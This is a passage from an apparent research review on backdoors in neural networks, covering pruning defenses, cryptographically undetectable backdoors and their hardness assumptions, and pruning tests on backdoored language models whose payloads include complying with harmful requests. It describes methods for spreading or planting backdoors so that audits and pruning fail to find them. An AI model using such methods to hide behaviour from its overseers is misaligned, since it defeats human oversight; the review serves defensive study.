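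A low attack success rate can also mean that a backdoor has been suppressed rather than removed. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers applied several defenses, including fine-pruning, to models that process both images and text, then trained the models further on poisoned examples. As few as 50 examples restored a high attack success rate in the pruned models, while models repaired with the paper's own method relearned the backdoor much more slowly. The paper takes this as a sign that pruning had left the backdoor's underlying structure in the weights. But a model that never had the backdoor can also learn it from poisoned examples, so the most important comparison is with how quickly such a model learns it.

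### Silent neurons with large weights

Fine-pruning and trojan subnetworks seem to give conflicting evidence about which weights carry a backdoor. Fine-pruning finds the backdoor in neurons that barely activate on clean inputs, and one might expect such neurons to have small weights. But the weights in a trojan subnetwork are large enough to survive repeated magnitude pruning.

These findings are compatible because a neuron's activity depends on the input, while its weights are fixed. For example, a neuron might output max(0, 5p − 1), where p is 1 if the patch is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. The neuron outputs 0 on clean pictures and 4 on patched ones. Fine-pruning removes it early because its average output on clean pictures is zero, but magnitude pruning keeps it for a long time because 5 is a large weight.

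Li and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. For each filter in a backdoored ResNet-18, they measured how much removing it increased the loss on clean pictures and on triggered ones, and compared both increases with the size of the filter's weights. Training usually includes weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero, so a filter that contributes little should end up small. But most backdoor filters were larger than clean filters that mattered equally for clean pictures. Li and colleagues attribute the excess to weights that serve the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that neurons with larger weights tended to respond more to the trigger.

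*Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) adds that backdoor neurons connect strongly to backdoor neurons in the previous layer, while clean neurons have hardly any connection to those earlier neurons. Together these findings suggest that a chain of large weights runs through the network and carries almost no signal until the trigger appears. Magnitude pruning would preserve such a chain and fine-pruning would break it, which would explain both sets of results. A direct test would check whether the weights in a trojan subnetwork belong to neurons that are inactive on clean pictures.

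Li and colleagues turned the observation into a defense that looks for filters whose weights are too large for their contribution to clean accuracy. It reduced the average success rate of ten attacks to 4.0% while lowering clean accuracy by less than one point. But large weights are no more reliable a sign of a backdoor than silence, because two of the ten attacks can produce backdoor filters with small weights, which are hard to tell from filters that do nothing. The defense also did worse when the attacker had poisoned fewer pictures. Against a simple patch backdoor from 5,000 poisoned pictures, it left a success rate of 0.47% and barely changed clean accuracy. With 250 poisoned pictures, it left a success rate of 10.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 85.8%. Li and colleagues think backdoor neurons are harder to distinguish from clean ones when fewer pictures are poisoned.

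They also found many hybrid filters, whose removal hurts both clean accuracy and the backdoor.

### Backdoors that share neurons with normal function

Liu and colleagues asked whether an attacker who expects pruning could place the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also use. They built such entangled backdoors for all three networks. In the face network, pruning did not reduce the attack success rate until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, pruning enough to reduce the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 4% with the original backdoor and by 55% with the entangled one.

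The full defense still cut the backdoor's success rate to 0% on faces and speech, but left it at 37% on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues explain that the backdoor's neurons now respond to clean inputs, so fine-tuning on clean inputs changes their weights. These backdoors were entangled with the networks' normal behavior but not spread out. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, clean and backdoor activity together occupied only 3–15% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer.

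A backdoor can also use neurons all over the network. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) first examined 12 existing attacks, many of which had been hard to notice in the pictures or in the network's internal features. The researchers measured how much adding the trigger to a picture changed each neuron's output on average. In the backdoored networks, a few neurons reacted far more than the rest. The researchers deleted the most reactive neurons in ten of these cases, and each time they found a cutoff that removed the backdoor and kept accuracy on clean pictures high.

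This measurement requires the trigger, so it shows that the backdoor can be removed cleanly, but not that an auditor could find what to remove. Defenses that work without the trigger had mixed results on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the 12 attacks, the attack success rate was 56% after fine-pruning and 16% after adversarial neuron pruning. Still, every attack failed against at least one of the nine pruning and fine-tuning defenses in the study.

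Xu and colleagues then built a backdoor that does not depend on a few prominent neurons. Its success rate stayed between 84% and nearly 100% after four pruning defenses, and at or above 77% after five fine-tuning defenses. Even a defender who knew the trigger, and deleted the neurons that reacted most to it, could no longer avoid reducing clean accuracy. The attacker in this scenario controls the whole training process and hands over a finished model, which is much more power than being able to add some images to a dataset. The same approach made several older attacks much harder to prune, so the choice of trigger and payload does not determine whether a backdoor is concentrated in a few neurons.

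The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes other attacks that spread a backdoor over several layers or tie it to overall properties of a picture, such as its style. It recommends that defenders combine evidence from many layers.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls only part of the training data can also make a backdoor less distinct. Qi and colleagues studied a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its later layers compute for each picture. Among pictures with the attacker's label, the representations of poisoned and clean pictures usually form two separate clusters. Several defenses use this separation to find and remove poisoned pictures before retraining. Qi and colleagues confirmed the separation for six existing attacks,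 and the strongest of the four defenses they tried found at least 96% of the poisoned pictures from each attack.

They then designed two attacks that reduce the separation between the clusters. The same defense found 6.9% of the poisoned pictures from the first attack, and the backdoor still worked 69% of the time after retraining. It found none from the second, and that backdoor still worked 95% of the time. The clusters moved much closer together but did not merge completely, and the attacks became easier to detect when the researchers used many more poisoned pictures.

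These experiments concern the detection of poisoned data, but one of the two attacks also appears in Xu and colleagues' pruning tests. Three of the four pruning defenses left it with a success rate of 68% or more. The fourth reduced this to 1.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 78.6%. Someone who can only poison data can therefore make a backdoor hard to prune without a large loss of accuracy, at least for a defender who does not know the trigger. Fine-tuning can still remove it with little loss. One fine-tuning defense, also applied without knowledge of the trigger, reduced the success rate to 1.2% and kept clean accuracy at 90.9%.

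### Why a backdoor can look like any other feature

All of these defenses assume something about what a backdoor looks like inside a network or in its training data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that such assumptions are unavoidable. They define a feature as any function that takes a picture and returns 1 or 0, such as "contains cat ears". By this definition, "contains the trigger" is also a feature. The network learns to associate each feature with a label, and without further assumptions, no one can tell from the training data which feature an attacker planted.

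They illustrate this with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. The trained network then tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The same correlation could have arisen without an attack if many owners had photographed their cats in hats. Even without an attack, a network trained on the unmodified dataset tends to answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a small tennis ball to a picture. In CIFAR-10, antlers similarly push the answer toward "deer".

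Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors without assumptions is ill-defined, and they list the assumptions behind existing defenses. Some defenses rely on poisoned pictures forming a separate cluster, which Qi and colleagues' attacks avoid. Others rely on the trigger being small, or on poisoned pictures not helping to classify clean ones. Pruning defenses also make assumptions. Fine-pruning, for example, requires that the defender's clean pictures do not activate the backdoor's neurons. If the trigger is a hat and some of the clean pictures show hats, those pictures will activate the neurons.

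The paper's own proposal is to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average performance on pictures with a certain feature when k of its training pictures have that feature. The feature's strength is then

s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated this for a red-square trigger by training 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10, and they use a cheaper approximation in their actual defense. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defense would have no reason to single out the attacker's. A defender who wants to keep the classifier useful does have a reason, however, because the stronger natural feature may be one that the classifier needs.

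The argument rules out a universal backdoor detector, but not defenses whose assumptions about the attack are correct. It also does not rule out a search by someone who can specify unacceptable outputs in advance, because specifying them already assumes something about the attack.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) reaches a related conclusion in a formal setting, where the defender must decide whether a given input is a trigger. The attacker may change the model in any way, but the attack has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Without that condition, defense is impossible, because if two functions differ on one input, either could be the original and the other the backdoored version. Cryptographic constructions can produce backdoors that are provably undetectable.

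### Where concentration comes from

Backdoors in these experiments are often concentrated in a few neurons, but they don't have to be. Training seems to tend toward this concentration when a simple trigger predicts a label and nobody works against it. Several of the 12 attacks that Xu and colleagues examined were designed to be stealthy, but their designers had focused on hiding the backdoor in the pictures or the internal features and had paid less attention to the weights. An attacker who also considers the weights can spread the backdoor across the network, so failing to find a compact backdoor is little evidence that a capable attacker hasn't planted one.

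When a behavior arises by accident, no attacker has spread it across the network, which removes one obstacle to removing it. But the behavior may still be spread out or entangled with normal function. In the tennis ball example, nobody planted the behavior or tried to hide it, yet deleting the neurons behind it would probably leave the network unable to recognize tennis balls.

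## Cryptographic backdoors and what their proofs rule out

Xu and colleagues built backdoors that resisted the pruning defenses they tried, but someone may yet invent a better defense. For some networks, cryptographers have proved that an attacker can evade all tests of a certain kind, including tests that nobody has thought of. These proofs usually assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. They mainly concern the third step of the inference, in which an auditor has to find the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

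### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of undetectable backdoors. In its main example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly wants to sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

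An honest company runs a training procedure and returns a model h, while a dishonest company runs a different procedure that produces a model h̃ and a secret key. The key lets the dishonest company compute a small change to any input x, giving an input x′ for which h̃ returns the opposite answer to the one it gives for x. This change is the trigger, and in some constructions it differs from input to input.

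A test D receives a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest". Cryptographers call such a test a distinguisher and measure it by its advantage:

Adv(D) = |Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

A test's advantage is the difference between the rates at which it flags backdoored and clean models, so a test that flags 30% of backdoored models and 25% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.05. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage close to zero. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. Black-box undetectability covers tests that only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while white-box undetectability also covers tests that read the architecture and all the weights. Pruning needs the weights, so only white-box proofs limit what a pruning test can do.

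### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box result applies to any model and relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In the backdoored model, a signature check runs alongside the original classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the model otherwise behaves like the original.

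Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this backdoor is black-box undetectable if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even if it can read the weights. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help, because a signature for one message is not valid for another.

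The signature check is explicit in the model's weights and easy to discover there, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. For some signature schemes, the check needs only four layers, which can sit beside those of the original classifier. Deleting these layers would leave the classifier unchanged, so the check is an ideal target for excision, but an auditor limited to queries could not learn that it exists. Whether a behavior is localized is therefore a separate question from whether an auditor can find it.

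Fine-pruning might remove the check even if nobody had noticed it, because the unit that signals a valid signature is inactive on clean inputs. Fine-tuning is less promising. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that it computes the same function but the gradient of every loss is zero. Gradient descent then can't change the network, but an auditor who tried it would have good reason to be suspicious, since ordinary networks change when trained.

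### Backdoors that stay hidden from someone who reads the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions cover only networks with one hidden layer. One of them uses random Fourier features, a method that draws the first-layer weights gᵢ and offsets bᵢ at random, never changes them, and trains only the output weights wᵢ:

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)))

The attacker trains the output weights honestly on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the key, but adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine. This flips the sign of the sum, which changes the classifier's answer.

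Detecting this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, where the task is to find an unusually short step between points. The other construction uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, in which someone has hidden a large group of mutually connected points in a random network of connections. Its guarantee is somewhat weaker because, as Eggen and colleagues note, a test's advantage shrinks as the network grows, but not as fast as cryptographers usually require.

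A client could demand proof that the company ran the right training procedure on the right data, and the backdoored model would still pass. The client would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

These backdoors have weaknesses. In the Fourier construction, the key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger attacks on this network than the key allows. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the random starting weights could survive ordinary training, which changes every layer.

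*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers deep networks trained by any procedure, but only if honest suppliers also obfuscate their models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. If suppliers normally released plain trained weights, an obfuscated network would stand out immediately. The proof requires one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation in which no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equal-size programs that compute the same function. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

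Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient attacker can trigger the resulting backdoor without the key, even with access to the weights, but the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. Someone who inspects the weights may therefore be able to tell that the model contains something unusual, but not to trigger it.

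### A backdoor that unlimited computing power barely detects

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks. Their theorem, published in July 2026, has three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A are independent draws from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
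2. The later layers approximately preserve distances. Two points that are close together stay fairly close, and two points that are far apart stay fairly far apart.
3. The inputs are lists of whole numbers in a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The key is a vector z of n entries, each +1 or −1. Adding z to any input x changes every entry of x but barely changes the network's output. In a system that compares pictures by their internal representations, someone could use such pairs of inputs to create false matches.

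The first layer turns x + z into Ax + Az, so if Az is almost zero, the later layers receive almost the same input as they would for x alone. For a typical z, each entry of Az has magnitude about √n. The dishonest trainer chooses z first and then draws the rows of A so that the terms in each entry nearly cancel, which reduces the magnitude to about √n · 2^(−n/m).

This is hard to notice because honest matrices also have such vectors. For a fixed z, a random row cancels to within κ√n with probability roughly κ, so all m rows do with probability roughly κ^m. There are 2^n possible vectors z, so the expected number that cancel every row is about 2^n · κ^m, which reaches 1 when κ is about 2^(−n/m). An honest matrix therefore almost certainly contains vectors that cancel its rows about as well as the planted one does, but nobody knows what they are, whereas the dishonest trainer knows the planted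 vector.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure undetectability by total variation distance, the largest advantage any test can have in telling honest and backdoored models apart, even with unlimited computing time. They prove that this distance is at most Õ(√(m/n)), where the tilde means the formula omits logarithmic factors. They define the backdoor's strength by comparing the distance between the closest outputs an efficient outsider can produce with the distance the key guarantees. This strength grows as 2^(n/m) divided by both √(nm) and the amount by which later layers distort distances.

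This example uses n = 10,000 and m = 100 and ignores constants and logarithmic factors. The total variation distance is √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so a test given equal numbers of honest and backdoored models is right at most 55% of the time. Including the logarithmic factor would roughly double the distance. The main term of the strength is 2^100, or about 10^30. Dividing by √(nm) = 1,000 leaves about 10^27.

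The later layers can greatly reduce this guaranteed strength. The leaky ReLU, a common activation function, multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, and the proof allows for the strength to fall by a factor of 100 at each layer. A network with ten layers would still have a guaranteed strength of about 10^7, but one with fourteen would have no guarantee at this size. A larger ratio of n to m would restore the guarantee.

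Bogdanov and colleagues give an efficient test that achieves almost the largest advantage possible, though that advantage is small. The test adds up the squares of all the entries of A. The forced cancellation removes a little randomness from each row, so in the example the expected total is about 999,900 instead of 1,000,000. The total normally varies by about 1,400 from one matrix to the next, so testing a single model reveals very little. But if a supplier had planted a separate backdoor in each of 800 models, a customer who tested all of them would find the average total about two standard errors too low.

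The experiments are small and do not test the theorem directly. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network to represent pictures of clothing, with a first layer of 256 rows and 784 columns. A linear classifier using these representations was about 89% accurate. For these dimensions, 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. In other tests, they planted vectors in matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. The planted vectors gave an Az of length about 10^−10, while the best solutions from three search algorithms gave 0.03 to 0.13. This planting is much stronger than the theorem allows for matrices of that size, so a test with unlimited computing power could recognize such matrices, although Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can.

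### Extending the idea to modern image classifiers

Constraint 2 excludes most ordinary classifiers, because they compress their internal representation into a few class scores. In work from May 2026, Eggen and colleagues tried to plant similarly undetectable backdoors in two standard image models, a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer. A trained classifier already has internal directions that separate one class from another. The attack amplifies one of these directions by changing the output layer's weights. A matching change to the input then pushes an image from its own class into the target class.

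Eggen and colleagues report high attack success rates and almost no loss of clean accuracy. Five defenses failed to stop the attack without making the classifier unusable: fine-pruning, clipping the weights, adding random noise to the weights, and two methods of reconstructing triggers. They conjecture, but do not prove, that telling their backdoored models from clean ones is infeasible. They assume the auditor has no clean version of the model to compare against.

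Choudhary and colleagues (2026) offer a proof for pretrained image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model whose weights have had random noise added, a kind of model that ordinary training does not produce. No proof yet covers a modern classifier trained in the usual way.

### A pruning test would be a distinguisher

Suppose an auditor prunes a network in stages, measures a quantity such as clean accuracy, the Trojan score or the size of the smallest reconstructed trigger at each stage, and then decides whether the network has a backdoor. This procedure takes a model and returns a verdict, so it is a distinguisher, and the undetectability theorems limit its advantage. In the example with n = 10,000 and m = 100, a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models can flag at most about 15% of backdoored ones.

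The same limit applies to a tool that examines internal features, to a detector trained on thousands of labeled models, and to any future method that uses only the model. It also applies to before-and-after comparisons, because if pruning typically lowered accuracy more in backdoored models than in honest ones, the size of the drop could be used to tell them apart. For the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the limit covers only efficient tests, which include pruning and retraining.

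This is consistent with the success of pruning on backdoored image classifiers. Those networks learned their backdoors from poisoned data, and no theorem shows that they are indistinguishable from clean networks. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning is unlikely to produce undetectable backdoors, since existing defenses can often find its statistical traces.

An auditor who obtained the key could easily confirm the backdoor. For Bogdanov and colleagues' networks, the auditor would only need to run the model on x and x + z and compare the outputs. Finding z from the weights is much harder, since an efficient method would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

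### Whether the hardness assumptions still stand

AI systems made several advances in cryptography and complexity theory in late 2026, so the proofs' assumptions are worth checking. The total variation bound does not depend on any problem being hard. If someone found a fast algorithm for lattice problems, Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoored models would remain just as hard to distinguish from honest ones. However, the key would no longer give its holder an advantage, because anyone could find collisions, even in honest models.

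The lattice assumption itself still seems safe. In November, Anthropic released results on lattice cryptography, and a new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assessed them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm that is much faster, at least for very large problems, but works only on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The backdoor proofs rely on general lattices, which need not have that structure. Anthropic reported no better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices and no better attacks with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of lattice cryptography, according to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

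OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long some logic problems take to solve, has also led to new attacks on lattice problems. Smart (2026) had ChatGPT derive one in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*. It runs in time of about 2^(N/√log N), where N is the size of the encoded problem, which is slightly faster than exponential but far slower than polynomial. Bogdanov and colleagues' main theorem assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, so such attacks do not affect it. The planted clique assumption also rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and none of these results provides one.

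On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems but said that the new post-quantum standards are not among them. The signature backdoor needs only one secure signature scheme, which can be built from any one-way function, so a weakness in particular schemes does not undermine the theorem.

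The security of indistinguishability obfuscation is less certain. The leading constructions depend on several assumptions at once, including some about elliptic curves, which much of today's internet cryptography also uses. If the unnamed weaknesses affect those assumptions, Kalavasis and colleagues' result would need a different form of obfuscation.

### Removing what nobody can find

None of these theorems rules out destroying a backdoor without detecting it. A defender can damage every model in the same way and hope that the backdoor is more fragile than the model's normal behavior. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor looks very fragile, because it depends on thousands of terms canceling almost perfectly.

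A rough calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how fragile. Delete each entry of A with probability p, and let kᵢⱼ be 1 if an entry survives and 0 if it doesn't. Row i of the damaged matrix A′ then gives

(A′z)ᵢ = (1 − p)(Az)ᵢ + Σⱼ (kᵢⱼ − 1 + p) Aᵢⱼ zⱼ

The first term is still almost zero. The second is a sum of n random terms, each with variance p(1 − p), so its typical size is √(p(1 − p)n), compared with √n for an ordinary vector. Deletion therefore leaves a residual about √(p(1 − p)) times the ordinary size, or about 10% of it for p = 1%. The table shows the results for n = 10,000 and m = 100, again ignoring constants.

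| Vector z | Typical size of an entry of Az |
|---|---|
| Random +1s and −1s | 100 |
| Best vector that known efficient algorithms can find | 10 |
| Planted vector | 10^−28 |
| Planted vector, after deleting a random 1% of A | 10 |
| Planted vector, after deleting the smallest 1% of A | 0.07 |

Deleting a random 1% of the entries leaves the key holder with a vector no better than one an outsider can find. Magnitude pruning does less damage because the smallest entries contribute little to the sum, and the key holder keeps a more than hundredfold advantage. Random deletion doesn't reveal whether there was a backdoor, but it removes the near-perfect cancellation from the weights, so it excises any backdoor rather than just suppressing it.

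Random deletion also changes the first layer's output on ordinary inputs by about 10%. The network would probably still work normally, perhaps after some retraining of the later layers, because its normal function does not depend on perfect cancellation, but an experiment would have to confirm this. A key holder who saw the damaged matrix might also be able to adjust z and recover some of the advantage.

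Damaging a model's weights without first locating the backdoor will not remove every backdoor. Eggen and colleagues' attack survived random noise added to the weights, presumably because it uses a direction that the classifier needs for its normal task. In that respect it resembles the entangled backdoors that survived pruning in image classifiers.

Other defenses do not change the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. If the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the average is nearly the same with and without that change, so the defender can suppress the backdoor without finding it. However, more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

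*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) makes assumptions about the correct answers rather than about the model. For example, suppose the correct answer f is a linear function of the input, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A user who worries that x might trigger a backdoor can choose r at random, run the model on x + r and r, and subtract the second output from the first. Even if an attacker prepared x, they could not have prepared either input that the model receives. The paper extends this idea to polynomials and some other functions. The method is far from covering language models, because few people would use a large neural network for a task whose answers were known to be so simple.

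A defender can also try to recognize triggered inputs as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies this defense in a formal setting where the attack has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. It shows that an efficient defense exists for every class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, however, there is no efficient defense for general circuits of polynomial size. It is not clear where trained networks fall between these two cases.

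### Behavior that training produces by itself

The white-box proofs all involve a trainer who deliberately builds a secret into the model. Most also require random weights that stay fixed during training, whereas developers of large language models normally train every layer. Gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't use a secret key and isn't designed to make its results look like those of another procedure.

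A model would also be unlikely to learn a cryptographic trigger by accident. Training can only reinforce what a model does on the inputs it sees in training, and a valid signature under an unknown key would practically never be among them. A behavior learned by accident is more likely to respond to something in the training data, or something similar, such as a date or a sign that the model is no longer in training. An auditor may still have trouble guessing the trigger, but these theorems give no reason to think that finding it is infeasible.

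The collisions in honest networks are a partial exception, since they are unplanned behaviors that no efficient audit can find. But no one else can find them efficiently either, and an ordinary user is extremely unlikely to come across one by chance. An attacker can use a collision only if they already know it, which is why the choice of random numbers matters so much.

The definition of undetectability also fits accidental behavior poorly, because it compares a tampered model with an honestly trained one. If honest training itself produces a hidden objective, the honestly trained models have it too, and a proof that the two groups are hard to tell apart does not show whether an auditor could find the objective in either.

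The proofs matter most to a customer who receives weights from a supplier that might be hostile. The customer can block the constructions that depend on tampered random weights by insisting on supplying the random numbers or by refusing networks with frozen random layers. A laboratory that audits its own training run already controls the random numbers and which layers are frozen, so its main difficulty is finding out what the model has learned.

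## Pruning tests on backdoored language models

The defenses in the last two sections mostly dealt with image classifiers, where a backdoor's payload is a single label. The fourth step of the inference is that backdoors in large language models are also concentrated in a small part of the network. Hughes and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with ToxScreen, their collection of about 800 backdoored language models. They expected pruning to destroy the backdoors before it destroyed the models' general abilities. The outcome depended on the payload and on how they measured general ability.

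### Five ways to prune 800 models

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It has four payloads: complying with harmful requests, writing in a very negative tone, labeling harmful messages as safe, and disparaging a particular person. They planted each backdoor by fine-tuning a model on a mixture in which usually 10% of the examples were poisoned. For each configuration, they also trained a clean control on the same mixture without the poisoned examples.

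Many of the backdoors were weak. The best backdoor for complying with harmful requests worked on 82% of triggered prompts in the 8-billion-weight model, but on 22% in the 4-billion-weight model. For the negative tone, the best success rate was 85% at 4 billion weights and 5% at 7 billion.

The researchers pruned every model in five ways. One method removed whole attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and another removed whole MLP layers, which process each position separately. The other three zeroed the smallest weights in the entire network, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. The researchers used sparsities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge.

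At 50% sparsity, removing attention heads reduced the average success rate of the compliance backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and removing MLP layers reduced it to 7%. MMLU scores fell to 0.43–0.45, about 75% of the original. The success rate of the negative-tone backdoor fell from 46% to about 26%, and MMLU fell from 0.58 to 0.44. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the compliance backdoor probably occupies a sparser circuit than the knowledge behind MMLU, while the negative tone is at least as spread out as general ability.

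They report no pruning results for the other two payloads. One of these, labeling harmful messages as safe, would have been the closest match to an image classifier's backdoor, because the answer is always the same word.

### Correcting for guesses

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing still scores about 0.25. The share of real ability that survives pruning is therefore

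(0.44 − 0.25) / (0.58 − 0.25) ≈ 58%

and not 0.44/0.58, or 76%. The table applies this correction to the results at 50% sparsity, using 0.58 as the original score throughout.

| Payload | What they removed | Attack success kept | MMLU score kept | MMLU score above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Attention heads | 48% | 76% | 58% |
| Compliance | MLP layers | 33% | 76% | 58% |
| Compliance | Individual weights across the full model | 10% | 52% | 15% |
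| Negative tone | Heads or MLP layers | 57% | 76% | 58% |

For compliance, the gap between ability and backdoor shrinks from 28 points to 10 when the researchers remove heads, and from 43 to 25 when they remove MLP layers. When they remove individual weights, almost nothing is left of either the ability or the backdoor. For the negative tone, the gap disappears.

The attack success rate needs a similar correction, because some models comply with harmful requests even without the trigger. Across the strongest compliance backdoors, one for each model size, the untriggered rate averaged 15.5% and reached 45% in the 12-billion-weight model. The trigger may therefore not have caused some of the original 21%. Hughes and colleagues do not give untriggered rates for the pruned models, so the size of this correction is unknown.

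Conclusions from pruning also depend on which ability the backdoor is compared with. An MMLU answer is one letter, while the compliance classifier checks whether the text actually carries out the harmful request. A damaged model could respond to the trigger as before but no longer write a usable answer. For example, Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, applied an ordinary pruning method to backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the average attack success rate fell from 81% to 37%. The models' conversation score fell by only 11%, but the share of programming problems they solved fell from 49% to 2%. By these measures, pruning damaged the backdoor more than conversation but less than programming. A fairer comparison for a compliance backdoor would be the pruned model's answers to harmless requests of similar length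 and difficulty.

Another experiment by Hughes and colleagues suggests that the compliance backdoor is not very separate from normal function. They planted backdoors while penalizing any change in the model's outputs and internal activations on clean examples. The negative-tone backdoors still succeeded about 68% of the time on average, excluding the 8-billion-weight models, which this training ruined. The compliance backdoors succeeded only about 9% of the time, down from 39% without the penalty. The researchers suspect that disabling refusals requires an internal change that conflicts with keeping the model unchanged on clean inputs.

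### High attack success in a ruined model

At 90% sparsity, MMLU accuracy fell to 0.24, no better than guessing, but the success rate of the negative-tone backdoor rose to 61–81%. This looks like a trojan subnetwork, with normal ability gone and the backdoor intact. It could also mean that the judge mistook broken text for negative text.

For this payload, ToxScreen's judge is another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its instructions describe strong negative sentiment as over-the-top, doom-laden or dramatically pessimistic writing, as opposed to calm, neutral or professional writing. It must answer yes or no and has no option for text that makes no sense. A model that has lost 90% of its weights, or most of its layers, probably writes a lot of such text, and none of it would sound calm or professional. (The description of the pruning experiment mentions only the compliance classifier,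 but that classifier does not measure tone, so the researchers presumably used their usual judge.)

The order of events also favors this explanation. In Chen and colleagues' classifiers, the attack success rate stayed high until further pruning destroyed the backdoor. In Hughes and colleagues' test, it fell to 26% and then rose well above its original level. A judge that misclassifies nonsense would produce this pattern. It is not obvious why a weakened backdoor would recover as the model loses more weights, and Hughes and colleagues do not mention any retraining.

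Untriggered rates would help here too. If the pruned models also sound negative without the trigger, they are like the broken classifier that always answers class 1. An even better test would prune the clean controls to 90% sparsity and show their output to the same judge. Results for random pruning alone would also help, since it did not produce a trojan subnetwork in the image classifiers. Even if the effect is real, it would not show that the backdoor fits in a tiny part of the network, because a tenth of the smallest model is still about 100 million weights.

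Pruning also can't safely be treated as a neutral probe, because it can make a model that looks harmless begin to misbehave, as Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*.

### When nonsense counts as compliance

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *BackdoorLLM* that compliance backdoors withstand pruning much better than the ToxScreen results suggest. They pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat models with five kinds of trigger and two opposite payloads. Pruning reduced the average attack success rate from 84% to 27% when the payload was to refuse harmless requests, but the reported rate fell only from 96% to 86% when the payload was to comply with harmful ones. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by more than half in both cases.

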